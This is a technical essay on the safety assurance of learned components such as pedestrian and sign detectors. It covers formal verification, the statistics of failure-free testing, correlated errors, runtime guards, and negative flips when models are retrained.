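Networks with 300 ReLUs became the standard example of formal verification. ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones, used a table of more than 2 GB, which researchers replaced with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network takes the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, along with both aircraft's speeds, and scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters,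 but these could not rule out errors between the tested points.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a program that searches for an input that makes a neural network violate a given property. Showing that no such input exists proves the property. The program saves time by deciding whether a ReLU is active or inactive only when the search requires it, and it never came close to having to decide all 300 ReLUs in the network.

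They used this program to prove that, for all 42 networks they checked, the advice is never "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is straight ahead. They also proved a property about distant, slower aircraft for 41 networks, but ran out of time on the other four. Checking that property took about 110 hours of computing. They also found an input for which one network contradicted the original table. Simulations had already suggested this error, and the developers planned to remove it by retraining.

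Another property stated that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks checked. The networks strongly tended to repeat their previous advice, which the engineers decided was acceptable. The program had found real counterexamples, but people had to judge whether the network or the written property was wrong.

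These proofs have limits even for such small networks. Katz and colleagues didn't prove that an aircraft following the advice would avoid a collision, which also depends on how aircraft move. Their program used floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could in principle make a proof wrong.

### Properties for images, and what verifiers can handle now

ACAS Xu suits formal verification because its inputs have plain meanings. An engineer can specify that another aircraft is straight ahead and within a given distance by setting limits on two numbers. No program can prove that a detector finds every pedestrian, because nobody can express "the image shows a pedestrian" as limits on 361,000 pixels.

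An engineer can write a property about a single picture. For example, if a person has confirmed that a photograph shows a child, the property might require the detector's confidence to stay at or above 0.448 when each pixel changes by up to one brightness level. The simplified detector with 100,000 pixels would fail this check, and the verifier would produce an altered image that testing with random noise would almost never find. If a detector passes, the proof covers an enormous number of images, but they all look the same to a person, so a child in another pose would require another photograph and another proof.

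Verifiers have improved greatly since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) compared 13 of them. The winner, α,β-CROWN, first calculates upper and lower limits for every neuron over the whole range of inputs. If those limits settle the question, it can stop without splitting the problem into cases. It runs on graphics processors and handles the main types of image network. The competition's problems range from ACAS Xu to VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, far more than SMIRK's detector.

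A verifier may not solve every problem posed for such a large network. A typical problem covers one image and a small permitted change to it, with a time limit. Ladner and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem. Their scoring awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, which shows how seriously they take a false proof.

Rounding also remains a difficulty, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic but the deployed network rounds. A case very close to the boundary can therefore fall on the other side when the network runs. For this reason, the 2026 rules don't penalise a counterexample that misses the output limit by at most 0.0001 when the organisers rerun it.

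The language for writing properties can now also express more. The competition's older format couldn't describe properties that compare two runs of the same network, such as the requirement that shifting an image by one pixel should leave the answer unchanged. A new version, released in 2026, can describe these properties, although verifying two copies of a network is harder than verifying one.

### Explanations in place of review

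Since reviewers can't read the weights, they may ask for an explanation of the output instead. Some methods try to explain the whole model, for instance by fitting a decision tree that gives similar answers. Reviewers can read the tree, but the car will run the network, so their review doesn't apply wherever the two differ.

Other methods explain a single output. A heat map colours the parts of an image that contributed most to the detector's output. If it highlighted the shirts of the people in orange, a reviewer would have reason to suspect that the detector was responding to the colour. But the detector could also be responding to the shape of the torso, which is a legitimate sign of a person. To find out, a tester would have to recolour the shirts and run the detector again.

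Explanations in words need even more care. Salay and Czarnecki distinguish descriptions of a model's actual reasoning from justifications, which a system learns to produce by imitating how a person might defend the same answer. A detector that responds only to the color orange could still come with the justification "It has legs and a head." They accept only descriptions of the actual reasoning as a basis for assurance.

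Even an accurate explanation of a model's output for one image covers much less than a code review. A reviewer who has read the braking rule knows what the car will do at 13.2 m without running the code, but would still have to guess how an image model will handle the next photograph, even after studying a thousand heat maps. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects developers who can't gain full insight into a model's internal logic to add other safety measures to reduce the remaining risk.

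## From component error rates to evidence of system safety

Reviewers can't check a detector by reading its weights, but testers can measure how often it makes mistakes on images. SMIRK, for example, missed 3.2% of pedestrians within 50 m. A certifying authority, however, wants to know how often the car will injure someone. To estimate that from the detector's error rate, engineers need to know how much a given amount of testing proves and what the rest of the car does when the detector misses someone.

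### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances in another. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean trials, a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. The borderline is

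(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. The 300 clean runs needed to limit an intermittent fault to 1% came from this formula. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, which is how Koopman and Wagner got from one critical taxi crash per 134 million miles to 617 million test miles.

For a target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, the formula gives three billion hours of failure-free flying, or about 342,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that failure rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. That figure covers only one of the many critical systems on each aircraft.

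*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far a driverless fleet would have to drive to show that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Any death would increase the distance needed. Estimating a similar death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars, and about 96 people would die in that time. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to make the same comparison for injuries.

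In a mailing-list thread called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one contributor asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 275 million miles in just over five months and 8.8 billion in 14 years. This is a fair point about cars already on sale, but it doesn't help an authority decide whether to allow them on the road in the first place. It also holds only if the manufacturer doesn't change the software during that time.

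### When the miles stop counting

The formula assumes that the trials represent conditions in service. Driving a mile on an empty freeway tests different things from driving a mile past a school, so the test miles need the same mix of conditions as the miles the public will drive. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to calculate the failure rate in one environment from the rate measured in another.

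Someone also has to notice every failure during testing. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at an earlier paper by the same two authors, notes that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible. But as the number of tests grows, the main doubt becomes whether the test equipment works and correctly judges each result. A system can drive a billion miles without a recorded failure in a simulator that draws every pedestrian clearly, and this would still provide little evidence that it is safe in fog.

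Software changes weaken the evidence from test results the most. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so a tester relying on test results alone has to run the new version for a long time before trusting it as much as the old one. Strictly, the count of miles driven restarts at zero with each version. If the fleet of 100,000 cars gets new software every month, each version covers about 52 million miles. Even if nobody dies, that supports only a claim of fewer than 5.8 deaths per 100 million miles, about five times the human rate.

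When conventional code changes, a developer can sometimes keep part of the earlier safety evidence by showing that the change affects only certain functions. Retraining a machine-learning model can alter every weight, which makes this much harder to show.

### Conventional software has the same problem

This arithmetic does not depend on how the software was made. Butler and Finelli of NASA wrote about hand-coded programs in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, waiting for a single failure would take 1.14 million years on one computer and 114 years on 10,000 computers.

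Littlewood and Strigini also examined whether developers could extrapolate from how fast a program improves as they remove bugs. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. Real programs can have many bugs that rarely cause errors. In some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. The imaginary fleet with 10,000 kinds of surprise presents the same difficulty.

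Testing works for more modest targets, especially in systems that rarely have to act. Under British guidelines for nuclear power stations at the time, safety-critical software was never assumed to fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure would support that figure. An emergency brake is similar in that it can miss a pedestrian only when one is present. But it can brake without cause at any moment, so testers need far more driving to show that this happens rarely enough.

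Aviation left failure rates for software out of its standard, DO-178, and relied on evidence about the process and the design. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the standard's drafters had examined ways of estimating such rates and trusted none of them enough to set a limit. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) states that no commercial air crash has been attributable to a failure of software certified under DO-178. That is true only if MCAS is excluded on the grounds that it did what its requirements specified.

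A good development process is limited evidence that the next product will be reliable enough. Suppose a company has used the same method on ten projects, and all ten products were reliable enough. Littlewood and Strigini give a standard formula for someone with no other information. After n successes in n attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For ten projects that is 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance that the eleventh product falls short. Littlewood and Strigini criticized the aviation standard for this reason.

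In their 2011 article they added that good practice is meant to remove faults altogether, so it is evidence that a program may be perfect, but not evidence for any particular failure rate above zero. This explains much of the trouble with learned components. The braking rule's code is short enough that we could believe it has no faults, but nobody can claim that about a detector known to miss pedestrians, however careful its developers were.

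Evidence about the design is also weaker. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the classical approach as requiring a nearly complete understanding of how critical components behave, which its supporters consider infeasible for machine learning. Assurance of a learned component therefore rests on a measured error rate, which testers can determine easily because it is so high, and an argument that the surrounding system can cope with the errors.

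### From missed images to missed pedestrians

A detector that misses pedestrians in 1% of images can sit in a very safe car. At ten images a second, one miss delays the response by a tenth of a second. Suppose the car can afford to lose almost a second, so that it fails only if the detector misses the same pedestrian ten times in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance of this is

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰.

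But if the misses are fully correlated, so that the detector sees a given pedestrian either in every image or in none, the chance is 0.01. The same test-set error rate is consistent with both cases, even though their probabilities differ by a factor of 10¹⁸.

Real detectors fall somewhere in between. A simple model adds one number, r, the chance of missing an image after missing the one before. The chance of ten misses in a row is then 0.01 × r⁹.

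| Chance of another miss after a miss | Chance of ten misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 50% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 90% | 0.4% |
| 100% (fully correlated) | 1% |

A high r is likely because a frozen detector gives the same output for the same image, and a child standing in the shade looks much the same a tenth of a second later. Whatever made the detector miss the child the first time, such as an unusual coat or a low sun, is usually still there.

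Borg and colleagues' results for SMIRK show that misses tended to cluster in the same image sequences. When a pedestrian was within 80 m, the system missed the pedestrian in about 2% of images. If those misses had been independent, about 0.4% of five-image sequences would have contained two or more. In fact 2.3% did, about six times as many.

Programs written by separate teams can also fail on the same inputs. A popular idea in the 1980s was to have several teams write the same program, run all the versions together and use the majority output. If three versions each failed once in a million inputs and their failures were independent, two or more would fail together only about three times in a trillion inputs. Butler and Finelli describe the best-known test of this assumption, by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together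 far more often than independence would predict.

Littlewood and Strigini explain why versions can fail on the same inputs even if the teams that built them never speak to each other. Some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure on an input is evidence that the input is hard and that the other versions are more likely to fail on it too. For example, a pedestrian half hidden behind a van is a hard input for any camera-based detector, whoever trained it.

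Testing can disprove independence but can't establish it at the failure rates that matter. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours, so independence predicts a joint failure roughly once in ten billion hours. If joint failures happen once in ten million hours, the system fails a thousand times as often as predicted, yet a hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failures.

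### An emergency brake for aircraft

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through every step from a safety objective to a detector's error rate. Its example is a system that alerts pilots if they are taxiing towards a No Entry sign, which marks a restricted area of an airport. A neural network looks for the sign in each camera image, and ordinary code counts the detections.

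The pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so the system is an extra layer of protection, and the safety assessment rates its failure as minor. The guidance allows one minor failure per 1,000 flight hours. To divide such an allowance among components, engineers use a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to the one they want to prevent. The share for missed signs is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one in 5,000.

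Conventional fault trees contain only hardware failures. Pai adds the learned component's misses, reasoning that a frozen model's response to any given image is fixed, but the images arrive in a more or less random mixture, so the wrong responses have a frequency. Butler and Finelli had modelled conventional software in the same way, but a neural network, unlike conventional software, fails often enough for that frequency to be measured.

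The geometry determines how many images the network gets. At the top taxiing speed of 15.4 m/s, the aircraft travels 46 m during the pilot's three-second reaction and another 20 m while braking at 6 m/s². The system must be able to detect a sign from 85 m away, which leaves 19 m, or about 1.2 seconds. Pai's system has 12 images in which to find the sign, and confirms it if the network detects it in at least six of them, in any order. It therefore fails if there are seven or more misses. If the network misses each image independently with probability m, the chance of failure is

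the sum, for i from 7 to 12, of C(12, i) × mⁱ × (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. A miss rate of 12.4% gives exactly the permitted one failure in 5,000. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, which gives one in 20,000 and so leaves some margin.

A detector that misses one image in ten is good enough here, though it would be useless alone. Designers can also accept a weaker detector if they require fewer detections to confirm a sign. The network could miss up to about 17.7% of images if five detections were enough, but only about 8.7% if seven were required. With a lower threshold, however, fewer mistaken detections are enough to cause a false alarm. Pai leaves false alarms for later work and acknowledges that omitting them makes the requirements too optimistic.

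The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but errors in consecutive images of the same sign are not. Pai acknowledges this and argues that the formula only sets the requirements, and that developers must then verify the system on realistic, correlated sequences. This is reasonable as long as they test the complete system on whole approaches to a sign. Checking only the 10% miss rate per image would not be enough, because if misses were fully correlated, the system would fail to confirm one sign in ten, which is 500 times the permitted rate.

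By the zero-failure formula, a direct test of the objective would need 3 / 0.0002 = 15,000 independent approaches without a failure. That is a large but not unreasonable amount of taxiing, particularly if some of it can be done in a good simulator. The same method would be impractical for an automatic brake whose failure could be catastrophic, because its objective would be one in a billion.

### How far a test score can be trusted

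The developers will never know the network's true miss rate, only its rate on the test images. Its error rate on everything it will meet in service, with each input weighted by how often it occurs, is called the generalisation error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the gap between the two:

probability that |true rate − measured rate| > ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²),

where n is the number of independent test images. Pai wants the true rate to stay below 12.4% when the measured rate is 10%, and allows half of that gap as the error, so ε = 0.012. Accepting a 0.1% chance of being wrong then gives n = 26,393.

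The inequality holds for any network and any mixture of images, which makes it attractive to an assessor who can't look inside the model. But the images must be independent and come from the same mixture as the images in service. At ten images a second, a camera would record 26,393 in 44 minutes, but most would be nearly identical. The test needs that many images from separate encounters with signs, in the weather and light of the airports where the aircraft will operate. If the mixture changes, the guarantee no longer holds.

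Greater precision also requires many more images, because halving ε quadruples the number. Determining an error rate to within one in a million by this method, with the same confidence, would take about 3.8 trillion images. The zero-failure formula requires far fewer, but it allows no mistakes.

Levy and Perl want regulators to base approval on statistics of this kind. An authority would set an acceptable failure probability and a range of inputs, and a developer would show by sampling that the system's failure probability stays below that limit, without having to reveal its weights. Their method makes many small random changes to an image and estimates how often the network's answer would become wrong. It then averages these estimates over a sample of images and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of the average.

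Requiring the authority to state a number would be an improvement, because a developer could no longer choose a convenient target after seeing the results. But the measurement is narrower than the proposal suggests, because it starts from images that the network already classifies correctly. It measures how fragile those correct answers are and leaves out pedestrians the network already misses. It also assumes that the network's scores follow a bell curve, or can be mathematically adjusted to follow one, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that this isn't always true.

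### Simple software around a learned component

Engineers can limit the harm a learned component can do by putting conventional software around it, instead of relying on the component's error rate. Suppose a neural network sets a car's speed. A few lines of conventional code read the clear distance ahead from a radar and calculate the highest speed from which the car can stop within that distance. With the earlier braking figures (0.65 seconds of delay, then 8 m/s²), a car with 16.8 m of clear road can travel at no more than 12 m/s. If the network outputs 15 m/s, the code overrides it.

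Engineers can now assure the limiter by conventional methods, with requirements, trace links and full coverage. Whatever the network outputs, the car won't hit the obstacle, provided that the radar reading is correct, the road is dry and the obstacle doesn't move. Most of the safety argument now rests on one formula and one sensor instead of the network's millions of weights.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) set out this architecture in detail for a British defence research laboratory. They surround a learned sensor with three kinds of guard:

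| Guard | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether conditions are ones the model can handle | A light sensor that detects when it is too dark for a drone's camera |
| Health | Whether the model's answer is stable | Running the model on slightly altered copies of the image and counting how many answers agree |
| Behaviour | Whether the output is within permitted limits | A maximum speed, lower in bad weather |

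When a guard detects a problem, conventional code takes a recovery action, such as slowing down, stopping or returning to the starting point. The guards in the main example don't use machine learning, because an assessor needs more confidence in a guard than in the component it guards.

This works best when an engineer can define "safe" using a few quantities that an ordinary sensor measures, and when the system has a safe state it can reach. A warehouse robot can stop. A car on a freeway can stop too, but a driver behind may not expect it, and an aircraft in flight can't stop. The guard has to react early enough to leave time for recovery, but if it reacts too readily, the recovery action itself may become a hazard.

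In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the field has drifted from asking for "safe use of AI" to asking for "safe AI", and that it should return to the former. They are clearly right about the speed limiter, but pedestrian detection is a harder case.

### A checker that has to see

The speed limiter works because a radar can measure a distance without recognising anything. But to check a detector's report that there is no pedestrian ahead, the guard would have to determine that for itself, and nobody could write rules for doing so. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models Are Central to AI Assurance*, identify this as the weak point of autonomous vehicles. Such a vehicle acts on a model of its surroundings built by learned perception, and nobody can assure by the classical standard that the model is accurate.

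The health guard catches some errors by flagging answers that change when the image is altered slightly, since such answers deserve little trust. But a detector can also be consistently wrong. If its training data contained no wheelchairs, it may miss a wheelchair user in every altered copy of the image, and the guard will then find no disagreement.

A second detector can check the first, but the designer has to decide what the system should do when they disagree. The table assumes two independent detectors that each miss 1% of pedestrians and report a pedestrian on 0.1% of empty roads.

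| Rule | Pedestrians missed | False braking on empty roads |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1% | 0.1% |
| Brake if either detector reports a pedestrian | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Brake only if both do | 2% | 0.0001% |

Neither rule reduces both missed detections and false alarms. A fire alarm can use the "either" rule because a false alarm is only a nuisance, but braking hard for no reason can cause a crash. SMIRK's second network works like the "both" rule because it can reject a detection but can't add one. It increased the number of missed pedestrians.

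Designers can also give the checker an easier task. In Salay and Czarnecki's example, a radar or lidar detects any obstacle, not just people, although the car then brakes for cardboard boxes too. Letting this check act only at short range can limit the false stops, because fewer harmless objects will trigger it, but by then it may be too late to avoid a collision. A car doing 12 m/s that starts to brake at 8 m/s² only 5 m from a pedestrian still hits them at 8 m/s, about 29 km/h. The lower speed may save the pedestrian's life, but the short-range check doesn't make up for a detector that misses people at 50 m.

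Adding sensors can improve detection. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors each find 90% of objects, a majority vote finds 99.1%. But they warn that sensors often share a weakness, such as an object missing from all their training data. Rain is less likely to make sensors fail together, because it makes each one worse but not usually in the same way at the same moment.

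Suppose each sensor still misses 10% of objects, but all five miss the same 2% because of a shared weakness, and their other misses are independent. The vote then misses about 2.5% of objects, compared with 0.9% if all misses were independent. Even with fifty sensors, if they all shared the weakness, the vote would miss at least 2%.

A designer can reduce shared causes of error by using sensors that work on different physical principles, training the networks on different data and giving the guard its own input instead of the detector's camera feed. The car can also compare each new reading with a prediction based on the last few. If one sensor stops detecting a pedestrian whom the others still detect, that sensor is probably wrong, and the car can keep the person in its model of the scene. But this helps only if at least one sensor detected the pedestrian to begin with.

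## What counts as a bug, and why retraining is not like correcting code

If every sensor misses a pedestrian, neither voting nor prediction can make up for the miss, so the developers have to change the software. With hand-written code, engineers call such a change a bug fix. What counts as a bug is less clear in a learned detector, because everyone expects it to miss some people.

### Fault, error and failure

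*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. Programmers usually use "bug" to mean a fault in the code.

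In the radar software, the fault is that the code stores the distance and then the closing speed in separate steps. This has no effect until the braking software happens to run between those steps. The computer then holds a new distance and an old speed, which is an error. If the car brakes too late as a result, that is a failure, but if the road is clear, the error does no harm and nobody notices it.

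Under these definitions, a system can also fail while meeting its specification if the specification doesn't adequately describe what the system is for. The braking rule fails in this way on ice, and so does any system with what ISO 21448 calls a functional insufficiency. Avižienis and colleagues also expect a dependability specification to state how often a system may fail and how badly. Permitting a certain failure rate is therefore an old idea, although software failure rates used to be hard to measure.

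### One missed pedestrian

Suppose a requirement allows a detector to miss 1% of pedestrians. In a test with 10,000 pedestrians, it misses 80, including a man in a dark coat. Missing him is a failure, because he is in the image and the output doesn't include him. But it is hard to say what the fault is. The detector has met its requirement, and no single weight is wrong in the way that typing 14 for 1.4 is wrong, so calling this one miss a bug gives the developers nothing to look for.

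A pattern of misses is more informative. Suppose the 10,000 pedestrians included 50 wheelchair users, and the detector missed 20 of them. It still passes, with an overall miss rate of 0.8%, but it misses 40% of wheelchair users. If each wheelchair user had a 1% chance of being missed, 20 misses out of 50 would be practically impossible, so these misses almost certainly have a common cause.

For a learned component, it is therefore more useful to define a bug as a group of failures that have something in common and happen more often than the safety case allows. The detector's failure on the man in the dark coat may be an example of such a bug, but the developers would have to test the detector on many more people in dark coats to find out.

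The aviation committee drafting a standard for learned components appears to take a stricter view. In their August 2025 slides, SAE International and EUROCAE state that a deployed model "is software and is either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. On the same slide, they equate safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance", so a correct model is presumably one that meets its thresholds, even if it makes some mistakes. They also allow a model to qualify with open problem reports, records of known problems that the developer hasn't fixed.

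On this reading, the yes-or-no verdict applies to the whole model, not to each output, so a correct model may still miss some cases, up to a permitted rate. It also means a developer cannot argue that a model that narrowly fails is nearly correct. However, the detector that misses 40% of wheelchair users would count as correct if its only threshold were an overall miss rate of 1%.

### Correcting a line of code

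Suppose a car with the radar fault brakes late for a pedestrian. Its log shows a time to collision of 2.33 seconds, but the true figure was 1.17.

The engineer first reproduces the failure on a test bench by forcing the braking software to run between the two storage steps, which makes it brake late every time. Next she locates the cause. The pedestrian was 14 m away, and 14 m / 2.33 s = 6 m/s, which was the closing speed of the previous object, so the program must have combined a new distance with an old speed. Only one place in the code writes those values, so she changes a few lines there to store both in a single step.

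Before releasing the change, she analyses its impact by searching for every function that reads the two values, and finds that the cruise control also uses them. She then reruns the forced-timing test, the four tests of the braking rule and the tests of the cruise control.

Besides the passed tests, the engineer can now explain why the fault can't recur. The program stores both values in one step, so nothing can interrupt it after storing only one, whatever the traffic. She can also argue that functions that never read these values will behave as before, provided the change hasn't disrupted their timing.

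### Correcting a detector

When the detector misses wheelchair users, developers can reproduce the error more easily because a frozen model gives the same wrong answer to the same input every time, but they will have difficulty finding the cause.

The developers first collect similar cases to find out how far the problem extends. To do this, they have to guess what "similar" means. The detector may be missing wheelchairs, or it may be missing anyone whose head is less than 1.4 m above the road, which would include many children. The developers then consider several possible causes.

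| Possible cause | How to check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples in the training data | Count the wheelchair users | Collect more images |
| Wrong labels | Inspect the rectangles around wheelchair users | Correct the labels |
| Reliance on a misleading cue | Change the background and run the detector again | Add images in which the cue is absent |
| Training that favoured common cases | Compare error rates for common and rare cases | Make errors on rare cases count for more in training |
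| Too little detail in the image | Ask people to label the same images | Use a better sensor |
| A gap in the requirements | Read them | Rewrite them, then check the data again |

The National Academies describe most of these causes. Their example of a misleading cue is snow in the background, which a system for telling bears from dogs used as evidence of a bear. For SMIRK, the last row of the table would be a sufficient explanation, because its developers required it to detect only upright pedestrians.

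Several causes may apply at once, and the evidence for each is circumstantial. If the developers find only 12 wheelchair users among 100,000 training images, a shortage of examples is a plausible cause, but they can test this only by adding more and retraining. Retraining alone could also change whether the network recognises a particular wheelchair user, since Jordan's networks made different mistakes even though they differed only in their seeds. To separate the effect of the new images from chance, the developers would have to train several networks with those images and several without.

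Suppose the team decides the data are at fault. It collects and labels 2,000 images of wheelchair users, sets some aside for testing and retrains the network with the rest. It then has to choose a new confidence threshold, because it chose the old one for the old weights. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google warned that hand-set thresholds can become invalid when a model changes. Finally, the team converts the new model for the car's computer, checks the conversion and repeats all the detector's tests, even those unrelated to wheelchairs. Some products also need a new approval.

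The images that prompted the investigation can't serve as tests if they are now in the training data, so the team needs new ones. By the zero-failure formula, if the model detects all of about 300 wheelchair users in independent situations, the team can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 1%.

The radar engineer located the cause of the fault and changed a few lines of code. This team has only a probable cause, and it has changed up to 7.5 million weights. It can put an upper limit on how often the failure will recur, but unlike the radar engineer, it can't show that the fault is gone. But retraining may also correct failures that nobody reported, whereas the radar fix corrects only the radar fault. For example, a detector that has learned to find people in wheelchairs may also find more people on mobility scooters.

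### New errors in a better model

Suppose the old detector was right in 95% of 10,000 tests and the retrained one is right in 96%. The number of errors has fallen from 500 to 400. It would be natural to assume that the new model fixed 100 errors and left everything else alone, but the same totals can arise like this:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 9,350 | 150 |
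| Old model wrong | 250 | 250 |

The new model fixed 250 errors and made 150 new ones, which researchers call negative flips. They are the machine-learning equivalent of a software regression, in which a case that worked before a change fails after it. A tester can't detect them from the accuracy figures and has to compare the two models case by case.

The totals also don't show how serious the errors are. If the 250 corrected cases are pedestrians 80 m away and the 150 new errors are pedestrians 15 m away, the retrained model is more dangerous despite making fewer errors. A team can check this by inspecting all 150 images.

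Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, used the ImageNet photographs to measure negative flips, which are images that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. When they replaced the network ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50, the error rate fell from 30.24% to 25.85%. The larger network corrected errors on about 9.28% of all images but introduced new ones on 4.89%.

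Every model update in the comparison produced negative flips, even when the design and data stayed the same. Two ResNet-18 networks trained in the same way had almost the same error rate, but on 6.44% of the images the first was right and the second was wrong. Many negative flips therefore come from the randomness of training rather than from the correction the developers wanted to make.

Training a network to recognise new kinds of object can also make it worse at recognising the old ones. Yan and colleagues trained one network on 500 kinds of object and another on those 500 plus 500 more. On images of the original 500 kinds, the error rate rose from 19.30% to 23.65%. For 8.05% of the images, the first network was right and the second was wrong. The second network could make more kinds of mistake because it had more possible answers. A developer who adds electric scooters to a detector's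 list of objects should therefore retest the detector on bicycles and pedestrians.

Newer models have the same problem. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares successive versions of openly available language models released between 2023 and 2025. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points in the five main updates. But on one set of programming problems, where the old versions solved between 43 and 125, the new versions failed on 10 to 17 of those, at least 8% in every update. One new version named the howler monkey as the loudest animal on Earth, although its predecessor had correctly answered the blue whale.

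Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which answers would get worse. The new model's confidence was the best predictor for multiple-choice questions, but measures of how much its output differed from the old model's were often more useful for programming and harder mathematics. No measure worked best everywhere, so a developer can't rely on any single one to pick out the cases that need retesting.

### Why a local change spreads

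Sculley and colleagues summed up the underlying problem as "changing anything changes everything". A learned model mixes its inputs, so if one changes, training may alter the weight it gives to all the others. They applied the same principle to training settings and the choice of data.

A toy detector with two measurements shows how this leads to negative flips. It measures how strong an object's upright edges are and how dark the object is, and calculates

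score = edges − w × darkness.

The detector reports a pedestrian if the score is above zero. Training first set the weight w to 1.0, because most dark upright shapes in the training images were shadows. The developers then retrained the detector to find a man in a dark coat, and w fell to 0.7.

| Object | Edges | Darkness | Score when w = 1.0 | Score when w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man in a dark coat | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.10 (missed) | 0.08 (detected) |
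| Shadow of a lamp post | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.10 (ignored) | 0.05 (false alarm) |

The developers wanted to change the answer for the man, but the same weight also determines the answer for the shadow. In the braking code, an engineer can add a condition that affects only one situation. A real detector has millions of weights, so training can separate the two cases more easily, but most weights still affect many images.

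A network forgets most when developers retrain it only on new examples. McCloskey and Cohen described this in 1989 as catastrophic interference, which most researchers now call catastrophic forgetting. They taught a small network to add one to a number, then trained it only on adding two. It quickly lost much of its ability to add one, because nothing in the second round of training penalised mistakes on the first task.

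The usual way to reduce forgetting is to mix old examples in with the new ones. Another is to penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2017. Neither method rules out forgetting, and researchers still disagree about how to predict it. Sheng and Lu report that Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found that forgetting closely followed how much a model's output probabilities had changed during training, but that Chen and colleagues (2025) found this measure inconsistent.

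### Fine-tuning

Developers can fine-tune the existing model, training it a little further in small steps, instead of starting again from random weights. This takes less computation and usually leaves the new model closer to the old one. But Yan and colleagues found that networks fine-tuned from the old weights still had negative flips, meaning they got some inputs wrong that the old model had got right.

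One way to reduce negative flips (images that the old network classified correctly and the new one gets wrong) is to add a loss term that penalises the new network for departing from the old network's output. The penalty is six times as heavy for training images that the old network classified correctly, so the new network has more freedom to change where the old one was wrong. With two ResNet-18 networks, this cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% and raised the error rate from 30.29% to 30.47%. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks in both the old and the new version cut negative flips to 1.70%, but a car's computer would have to do 16 times as much computation.

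*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) focuses on the margin by which a network scores its chosen answer above the alternatives. When margins are small, a slight shift in the boundary between answers can overturn a correct answer, even a confident one. Training that keeps the old margins wide should reduce the number of flips, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will still classify a particular pedestrian correctly.

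### Repairing weights directly

Other methods look for the weights responsible for a failure and change only those, which sounds much closer to correcting a line of code. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 ways of fixing image classifiers, ranging from retraining the whole network to adjusting single neurons. Across five networks, 63 combinations of method and network produced usable results. Only 11 of these fixed more than 5% of the errors without lowering overall accuracy, and ten of the 11 used methods that retrain or fine-tune the whole network.

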